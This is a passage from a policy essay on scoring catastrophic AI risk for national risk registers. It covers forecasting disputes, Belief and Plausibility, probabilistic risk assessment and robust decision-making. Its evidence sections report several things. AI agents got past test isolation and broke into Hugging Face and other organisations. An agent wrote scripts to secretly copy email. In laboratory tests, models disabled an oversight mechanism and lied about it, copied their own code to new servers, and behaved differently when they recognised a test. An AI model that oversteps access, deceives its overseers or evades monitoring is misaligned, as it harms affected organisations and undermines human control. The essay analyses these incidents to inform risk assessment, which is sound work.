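Forecasters who can't explain an estimate may still have a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

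1. The forecasters differ only on events with a true chance under 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. On those events, the better forecaster's average advantage is around 0.01 under the logarithmic score, a standard formula for marking forecasts.
3. Across all events, the advantage is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
4. Luck also affects the scores. Over N forecasts, it shifts the average by about √(0.1/N).
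5. For luck to matter much less than 0.0001, N has to be about a hundred million.

The Brier score, another common formula, would need about a trillion forecasts.

These numbers are enormous partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, very few of which concern rare events. A rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell them apart if both answered the same questions and all the true probabilities were below 1%. A simpler test needs even fewer. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters should expect about three of them to happen. The chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none happened, that would be strong evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated the risks.

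Exaggeration about rare events is therefore detectable in principle. But most forecasters have built their track records on much more common events, so the argument does succeed against their existing records.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. Logarithmic scoring also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of a range. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave these out because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. That rule is fair for judging a proposed ban, but a risk register needs a more even-handed one,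 because leaving out a real danger is as much a mistake as including a false one.

### Reasons the public can accept

Their political argument would apply even if the forecasts were somewhat better. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would greatly burden the people who use them. The minister could not adequately justify this by saying that forecasters think the risk is 3% if the forecasters couldn't explain that figure.

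Probability estimates can also be hard to interpret. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their view, experts give precise numbers to vague fears, and policymakers then interpret those numbers just as vaguely.

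How much justification a forecast needs depends on what the government does with it. The essay accepts a lower standard for less drastic measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. Adding a loss-of-control scenario to the National Risk Register would not restrict anyone's freedom and would mostly take up officials' time. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban based on a probability estimate than against including such an estimate in the register.

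### The case for stating a number anyway

Defenders of forecasting point out that everyone who discusses AI policy makes predictions. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is also a forecast, but a vague one that is hard to prove wrong. A number lets other people see exactly where they disagree and follow how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, when commentators still disagreed about whether it would happen.

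Accountability works well for a question like that one, which had an answer within months, but it can't work for extinction by 2100. A long-range estimate does, however, constrain short-range ones. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% but would raise it to 5% if AI agents blacked out a city. To be consistent, the sceptic must give the blackout no more than a 2% chance, because 2% × 5% is already 0.1%. A government can check short-range forecasts like this against events, so it could ask its experts for several alongside any estimate of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects, provided the questions measure something useful.

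Readers raised a different objection in comments on AI as Normal Technology. If nobody can estimate the risk, one asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger? Another wrote that any set of priorities reflects a judgement about likelihood, even if its author claims to be uncertain. A third replied that the costs of restricting AI might be enormous and that ignorance was no reason to overlook them. Together, these comments make a good case that ignorance is not an argument for either action or inaction, but they don't make the extinction estimates more reliable.

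The objection also applies to *AI as Normal Technology*, the fuller account that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute the following year. It presents AI as a technology that people and organisations will continue to control. They do not try to quantify probabilities, but they describe this future as the median outcome, which is a claim about likelihood. A risk register, however, scores a reasonable worst case rather than the median. Even if they are right about the median, a much worse outcome could still have a 10% chance.

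In that essay, they advise reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their position, lists four kinds of resilience measure. The first protects democratic institutions, the second builds the technical and policy capabilities that defences need, and the third helps however AI develops. A government could adopt these three without settling the dispute. The fourth assumes that AI stays under human control, so adopting it means relying on one side being right.

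### Nuclear miscalculation and new pandemics

Requiring a good reference class or an accepted theory before scoring a danger would also cast doubt on some existing register entries. Pandemics recur, so their past frequency is a fairly good basis for scoring a new one, but it is a poor guide to the risk from an engineered pathogen, which has no comparable history.

The probability of nuclear war through miscalculation is much harder to estimate. No two countries have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons in 1949. If the annual chance had stayed constant, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual chances above 3.8%. An annual chance of 3.8% amounts to 18% over five years, so the record alone is consistent with a score in any of the four lowest British likelihood bands. No accepted theory predicts how leaders behave in a crisis,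 and published estimates vary as widely as those for AI.

The difference between nuclear war and AI is one of degree, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept is true of reference classes in general. If highly capable AI agents had been in use for two years, the same calculation would rule out only annual chances above 78%. Even that overstates the evidence, because new models can behave differently from old ones. An assessor could reasonably give AI a much wider range than nuclear miscalculation, but refusing in principle to score AI while scoring nuclear miscalculation is harder to defend.

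The argument is also much weaker against scoring smaller disasters. AI agents have already broken into real computer systems, and ordinary cyber attacks provide plenty of data on how long hospitals and banks take to recover. An assessor scoring an attack by AI agents on essential services would have some evidence to work from, but would still have to make some bold assumptions. The case against extinction probabilities is therefore a reason to describe extinction in words, as the Dutch analysts do with their wildcards, while scoring more limited events.

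### Separating ignorance from chance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that a single probability is a poor way to describe catastrophic AI risk, but he still wants officials to use numbers. The title of his paper, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), uses a slang term for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The paper distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Probability describes randomness well, but most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance.

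His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers describe the chance of rolling a star:

- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because you know of one star among six sides.
- Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against a star leaves open, is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank.
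- Probability is 1/3, if you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen.

An expert on AI could divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Belief is the share given to evidence for a catastrophe, and plausibility is that share plus the share given to ignorance. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the share for a catastrophe by the sum of the shares for and against.

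He applies this to a study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and worried experts put it at 25%, and considers what each group could have meant.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In the table, the worried experts and the sceptics have identical evidence for a catastrophe, and their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 solely because they disagree about how strong the case against one is. Nobody asked the experts to divide their answers this way, so the table shows only a possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. The worried experts gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent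 one, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to be slow.

Converting the shares to a probability can give a badly misleading result. Suppose an expert assigns 20% to evidence for a catastrophe, none to evidence against it and 80% to ignorance. Dividing the 20% by the total evidence for and against, which is also 20%, gives a probability of 100%. The shares are more informative if officials leave them unconverted.

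Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each estimate reflects ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because both have some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest reflects evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a common formula, gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming and adds that experts have had less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability.

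Officials could follow his proposal without using these formulas. They would still ask how likely a catastrophe is, and would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

A government that used the answers to rank risks would get two lists, one by Belief and one by Plausibility. If a flood had a Belief of 8% and a Plausibility of 12%, and loss of control over AI had a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 60% (all invented figures), the flood would rank higher on the first list and AI on the second. The wide gap between AI's two figures would be a reason to fund research, and a bar on the register could show it at a glance. But a high Plausibility can't justify a high rank by itself, because almost any poorly understood danger has one.

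### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Engineers had a similar shortage of past disasters when they assessed spacecraft and nuclear power stations. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of smaller events and estimates each one. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have turned this into a method for AI systems:

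1. Choose a feature of the system, such as an ability to plan, knowledge of biology or access to the internet. Assessors can also start from a part of society that the system could damage.
2. Write a chain of events that connects the feature to serious harm. Assessors work forwards from what the system can do and backwards from the harm.
3. Estimate the chance of each event, given that the earlier ones have happened.
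4. Multiply these chances and place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from about 1 in 10 or more to less than 1 in a trillion.
5. Place the harm in one of six severity bands, then read off a risk level from 0 to 9.

Assessors must record their evidence and assumptions throughout. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can use that result as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembles real use.

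A simple estimate of the risk from misuse multiplies the chances of three steps. In an invented example, there is a 60% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and a 5% chance that the misuse causes a disaster. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.3%. The uncertainties also multiply. If the three chances could be as low as 30%, 3% and 2% or as high as 90%, 30% and 15%, the overall chance could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 4%.

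Multiplying a long chain of probabilities also tends to give a small number. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay listed five things that would have to go wrong before AI took over, with chances of 95%, 65%, 20%, 50% and 15%, which multiply to 0.9%. Another commenter replied that there are many possible routes to disaster and many companies building AI. Ten independent routes, each with a 0.9% chance, would give a total of about 9%, so an assessor has to look for missing routes as carefully as for missing steps.

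The method partly answers the complaint that forecasters don't explain themselves. A citizen who rejects the 0.3% can see which step to dispute, and an official can see which step most needs evidence. Tests can help with the first step and crime records may help with the second, but the last will often still be a guess. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them. They argue that a broad band with written reasons is still better than an unexamined intuition, and that "uncertainty alone does not justify inaction".

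The method's likelihood bands would clearly improve a national ranking of rare risks, because they separate a 0.1% chance from a 0.001% chance, while the British register puts every chance below 0.2% in one band. But the method assesses one AI system at a time, and a government would have to change it to cover all the systems its country faces at once. It would also have to change how the method handles disagreement. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps the highest well-supported estimate to avoid underestimating a danger. This is sensible for a company choosing safeguards, but in a national assessment it would push AI up the ranking unless officials treated floods and pandemics the same way.

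### Choosing policies that work in many futures

Governments can make some decisions without a forecast. Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed at RAND from the early 1990s, starts with the policies a government could adopt and tests each one against many possible futures. They were working on climate change and on the transition of communist countries to market economies, where they thought predictions were especially unreliable. They look for near-term actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

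One way to compare policies is by regret, which *Lecture 04*, a set of university slides from 2025, defines with a formula adapted from Lempert's work. In simplified form:

regret = value of the best policy in that future − value of the chosen policy in that future

The table uses invented costs in billions of pounds, including both the price of the policy and the damage that still occurs.

| Policy | AI danger is small | AI danger is moderate | AI danger is severe | Largest regret |
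|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 | 65 |
| Prepare for AI incidents | 2 | 8 | 60 | 25 |
| Restrict the most capable AI | 30 | 32 | 35 | 30 |

Doing nothing is the best policy if the danger is small, but in the severe future it is 65 worse than restriction. Preparation is never more than 25 worse than the best choice, so it has the smallest maximum regret, and finding this doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

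Probability still plays a part, because someone had to decide which futures to include. If the severe future did twice as much damage under the first two policies, the largest regret from preparation would rise to 83 and restriction would come out best. An analyst who left that version out as too far-fetched would be judging its likelihood.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call for policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. But the second condition covers only the mildest future. In the table, preparation would narrowly fail that condition unless the same work also helped against ordinary cyber attacks. One of the commenters asked why a policy shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high, as a test across all the futures would require.

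*The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used the method and related ones in its assessments. The method is harder to apply to AI than to climate change, because analysts have fewer models that can calculate a policy's results in thousands of futures. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, describes existing AI scenarios as much more illustrative than comprehensive. The five futures in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* would be a starting point, since officials designed them for testing policies.

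Robust decision-making ranks policies, so it can't show whether AI belongs above or below a pandemic. But it can reduce how precisely a government needs to know the probability. Suppose only the small and severe futures in the table were possible. Preparation would have a lower expected cost than doing nothing if the severe future had more than about a 5% chance. Restriction would have a lower expected cost than preparation only if that chance was above 53%. A minister who wanted to prepare would have to persuade the public that the chance was more than about 5%, but wouldn't have to choose between an expert who said 10% and one who said 40%.

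## What tests and incidents show about likelihood and severity

A minister who only needs to know whether the chance of a severe outcome is above 5% still has to base that judgement on something. To score an AI risk, an assessor needs evidence on four questions:

- whether AI systems could cause the harm
- whether the systems, or the people using them, would do so
- whether the safeguards would fail
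- how large the harm would be

Capability, intent and safeguards determine the likelihood of harm, and the size of the harm determines the impact. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide loss of control into capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. Strong evidence on one factor can't make up for missing evidence on another. A test may show that a system can break into a company's network, but an attack is still unlikely if nobody would instruct the system to carry one out and it has no tendency to do so on its own.

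### Whether AI systems could cause the harm

The clearest evidence on capability concerns cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level security puzzles. No model had solved a puzzle at that level before April 2025.

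AISI found that in May a newer version of the same model finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. A second developer's model also succeeded, which is better evidence that the April result was not a fluke.

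The simulations were easier than a real attack in several ways. The attacker started with access to the network, no defenders responded, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But results were still improving at the largest computing budget AISI tried, so an attacker with more money might do better. An assessor could reasonably accept that the model can attack a small supplier with poor security, while leaving open whether it can attack a nuclear power station.

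The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But a model can answer expert questions about biology without making a novice any better at laboratory work, which depends on practical skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The trial compared those who had help from large language models with those who did not, and found no significant difference on its main outcome. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received the help, and independent judges assessed the outcomes.

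The trial's result is a good reason not to raise the score for a biological attack based on written tests alone, but it doesn't show that AI gives no help. If 5% of novices could complete the work without AI and 10% could with it (invented figures), a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. The models also date from mid-2025, and a trial of novices can't show how much AI would help a trained scientist.

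### Whether systems or their users would do it

There is little doubt that some people intend to use AI for cyber attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Far fewer people want to release a pathogen, and hackers' behaviour is a poor guide to how many do.

The best evidence on AI systems that act without a human attacker comes from incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning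 about AI agents rings true* reports that this intrusion lasted about two and a half days, between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI acknowledges that these actions conflicted with the goals of the assigned tasks and describes them as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and there is no sign that they aimed to damage it.

Other cases followed or came to light later. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, counts five from July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations in three of Anthropic's tests. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* adds a case, made public in September, in which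 an OpenAI agent doing research broke into a national healthcare database in Australia.

These cases differ in how strongly they indicate intent. In some, according to TechRadar, a configuration error had left a route to the internet open, and the models' instructions described everything around them as a simulation. A model that attacks a real company after being told its surroundings are simulated has made a different mistake from one that breaks through a barrier, even though the company suffers the same intrusion. An assessor who counted both as signs of a dangerous tendency would overstate that tendency.

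On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and the incident did no damage. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour was caused by safety training intended to make models resist malicious instructions.

Incidents can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without an incident. A British study comes closer to giving a rate. Cross reports that AISI found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 15%.

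An assessor couldn't enter the test's 8% rate of unauthorised actions on a risk matrix, which records the chance of a national emergency over several years. If companies ran a million comparable tasks a year, that rate would mean 80,000 unauthorised actions. Either most of these would be too minor for anyone to notice, or ordinary tasks provoke them much less often than the test did. The study alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two would lead to very different risk scores.

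### Whether the safeguards would fail

The July breach shows that isolation can fail, but it did not fairly test all the protections on a commercial product. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, and the model mainly responsible was a research model used only internally.

OpenAI's own supervision is more worrying. The behaviour behind the breach emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, so its monitoring can't have ended the intrusion.

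OpenAI concluded that alignment (the match between a system's aims and its developer's) had failed as much as security had. The difference matters to an assessor because engineers can permanently close a particular gap in a network. If the agents' aims are also at fault, the same behaviour could return wherever another gap exists, including in organisations with much weaker security than OpenAI's.

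There is much less evidence about whether the new safeguards work than about how the old ones failed. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach. Their 91-page report covers only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, adds that METR did not evaluate the measures OpenAI took afterwards. An assessor in late 2026 therefore has to take the new safeguards largely on trust.

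Testing safeguards is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator, carried a report that OpenAI was seeing more of this in its newer models. If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, an assessor can no longer be more confident in a safeguard just because it has passed more tests.

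### How large the harm has been

The documented harm from these incidents is small by the standards of a national risk register. Companies lost control of some of their systems for days and had to investigate and repair them. Nobody has publicly linked a death to the incidents, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face appears to have published an estimate of the cost.

A rough upper figure is still possible. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold Security has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. If each cost $10 million, which is probably far too much for most, the total would be $590 million. The table compares this total with other losses.

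| | Loss | Compared with the 59 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 59 agent incidents at an assumed $10 million each | $590 million | – |
| Adjusted US threshold for a national event | $1.4 billion | 2.4 times |
| IT outage of July 2024, largest US companies only | $5.4 billion | 9 times |
| Hurricane Maria | $90 billion | 150 times |
| Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 24,000 times |

Even on that generous assumption, 15 months of incidents together would not amount to one national event in the United States. The difference in deaths is greater still, since Covid-19 killed millions of people and the lowest British fatality score starts at one death. (The comparison covers agents that acted against their operators' wishes. It leaves out crimes in which AI did what the criminal wanted, and those have cost much more.)

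The public record is probably incomplete. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents in Manifold's list, although OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after it began. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. ITPro relays an unconfirmed claim that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but readers can easily check its complaint about missing details against the disclosures.

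A register scores impact by the reasonable worst case, not by the harm so far. An assessor would therefore ask what harm the July agents could have done with the same access at a hospital group or a power company, and could estimate much of this from ordinary cyber attacks and IT failures. Some of that harm, such as lost privacy after a breach of health records, would not show up in a cost estimate. Assessors have no comparable evidence for permanent loss of control. None of the incidents came near it, so they provide no evidence about how much harm it would do.

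### How strong the evidence on loss of control is

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. A system would have to avoid oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from intervening, probably all at once. Their evidence came mainly from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code to new servers. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers.

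They also list what nobody knows yet:

- There are few detailed accounts of how the relevant abilities and tendencies might develop, or of how uncertain those accounts are.
- Nobody can say at what point a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be compulsory.
- Abilities may combine in ways that researchers don't understand, so a model could pass that point unnoticed.
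- The evidence can't show whether today's behaviour would grow into loss of control as systems improve.

The review covered only research published before December 2025, and part of it is now out of date. It found that agents could not sustain long autonomous operations, yet the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted more than two days. But its overall judgement still holds, because its definition requires control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain, and both companies regained it. Lianhe Zaobao similarly distinguishes a single intrusion from a system that can hold resources for a long time and stop people from intervening.

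In a later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how far to trust 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. They called a study's evidence speculative if it was inadequate on any of these, whatever it had found.

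| Property | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several independent demonstrations, mostly in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in scoring) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour is rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and learning the wrong goal in training | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
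| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found evidence against it |

Their overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They stress that this describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. An assessor therefore can't convert it into a likelihood band, and would be wrong to read it as "unlikely".

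Uuk and colleagues reach a more cautious verdict than their choice of studies might suggest. They selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and three of the six researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. Both would tend to make the evidence of risk look stronger. However, they covered systems only up to mid-2025, which could make it look weaker.

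Uuk and colleagues' finding on situational awareness seems to contradict Bengio and colleagues, who report that leading models are starting to show it reliably. The two reviews rely on different evidence: Bengio and colleagues mostly cite models that recognised they were being tested, while Uuk and colleagues gave weight to studies of what models know about themselves, where a correct answer may come from memorised text. Uuk and colleagues also found that this judgement was the most sensitive to scoring. Stricter marking would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous marking could have made it "weakly plausible". A government that asks about "situational awareness" without specifying which kind could get opposite answers from two competent reviews.

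None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. For the most dangerous properties, better studies may be impossible, because no responsible researcher would release a self-copying system to see whether it spread. A register that required the same standard of evidence for AI as for floods might therefore exclude loss of control until it had happened. Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the standard to the kind of risk. That is reasonable, but a lower standard also needs limits, or the register would include any catastrophe that nobody could safely test.

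The 2026 incidents involved real companies and networks, so they have some of the realism that the experiments lack. They are less useful for finding causes, because an experimenter can change one instruction and rerun the test, while investigators of the July breach had to reconstruct what happened from records.

### Precursors or proof of recovery

People who study accidents often treat a near miss as a warning. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 independent experts, took that view of the July breach. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's summary of its first brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not ensure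 that people could keep control of more capable agents.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to his lectures (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The main elements missing were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

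The incident is good evidence that agents will cross boundaries in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence that they will try to keep power, which the worst scenarios require. An agent pursuing a better test score may stop once it has one, and it has no particular reason to resist being shut down. Christiano's estimate depends on a wider argument about how training shapes models, and the breach supports only part of that argument.

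The more reassuring reading is that the system worked in the end. As a manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar, people stopped the agents, the companies recovered, and tests exposed the weaknesses before criminals could exploit them widely. Narayan thinks existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and even the UN panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected basic security. If so, fairly ordinary improvements could make such breaches much rarer.

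But the record of recovery covers only 15 months. Even if disasters on a national scale happened 2.4 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. So if none of Manifold's 59 incidents did harm on that scale, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 2.4 a year, which no serious forecaster has proposed. It would still be consistent with every band on the British likelihood scale.

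The agents in these incidents were also fairly easy to recover from because they didn't resist. Those recoveries are weak evidence that operators could recover from a system that hides, copies itself or anticipates their next move. OpenAI took six days to notice anything, which suggests that a system trying to hide would have had time to do so.

Both readings can be right. The incidents suggest that breaches happen more often than an assessor might have assumed in 2025, and the recoveries suggest that each breach is less likely to become a disaster. The figures below are invented.

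| | Breaches a year | Chance that each becomes a national emergency | Annual chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| After, with some credit for recovery | 40 | 0.2% | 8% |
| After, with much more credit for recovery | 40 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

If breaches become 20 times as frequent, the chance that each becomes a national emergency must fall by more than a factor of 20 before the overall risk declines. Fifty-nine incidents are too few to justify lowering the estimate that much. Even if they were a random sample, they would show only that fewer than about 5% of incidents become national emergencies, which an assessor whose initial estimate was 1% would already have believed.

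The evidence from 2026 justifies a higher likelihood score for an attack by AI agents on essential services than an assessor would have given a year earlier. The recoveries are more useful for scoring impact, because they suggest that such an attack would probably last days or weeks and that people would regain control. The incidents also make some of the early steps toward permanent loss of control more credible, but the later steps remain almost untested, so an assessor who sharply raised or lowered the score for that risk would be relying mostly on theory.

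## Whether a high ranking justifies spending on AI before other risks

A higher score for loss of control would move AI up a national risk register, but it wouldn't settle how much a government should spend on reducing that risk. Spending should depend on how much harm each measure would prevent for its cost. That depends partly on how much harm the danger could do, which a ranking compares, but also on whether anyone can reduce the risk and what the government already does about it.

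### How rank and priority come apart

Suppose a government could spend £100 million a year on one of three dangers. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Expected deaths a year | Share the money would prevent | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | £20 million |
| Pandemic | 800 | 5% | 40 | £2.5 million |
| Dam failure | 20 | 60% | 12 | £8.3 million |

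AI ranks first by expected deaths and last by value for money. Dam failure is the smallest of the three risks, but engineers know how to repair dams. If the AI measure prevented 5% of the expected deaths instead of 0.5%, it would save 50 lives a year and AI would rank first on both counts. The order of spending therefore depends on the share of expected deaths each measure would prevent, which no register contains.

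Past spending also matters, because a sensible government funds the best measures first. If it had already spent the £100 million on pandemics, the next £100 million might prevent only 1% of the deaths, or 8 a year, and the dams would be better value.

The MIT and Queensland panel's estimates give some evidence on how far people could reduce AI risks. The panel estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. It estimated a similar cut for competition between developers or states, which it rated as a less severe risk. But nobody asked the panel what the mitigations would cost, and MIT quotes one member who thought the potential for catastrophic misuse would remain even with safety measures.

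### The price of a small cut in risk

Governments often compare safety measures using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate the figure mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Researchers also survey people and look at what they pay for products such as smoke alarms.

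The same method can value a cut in the risk of everyone dying. For a country of 340 million people and a cut of 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000):

340 million × $10 million × 0.0001 = $340 billion

The cut in risk would save 34,000 lives on average, though in reality it would save everybody or nobody. A cut a thousand times smaller would be worth $340 million. A programme that achieved the larger cut and one that achieved the smaller cut might have the same staff and research plan.

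Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only American lives and give no weight to the existence of future generations. Their argument has four steps:

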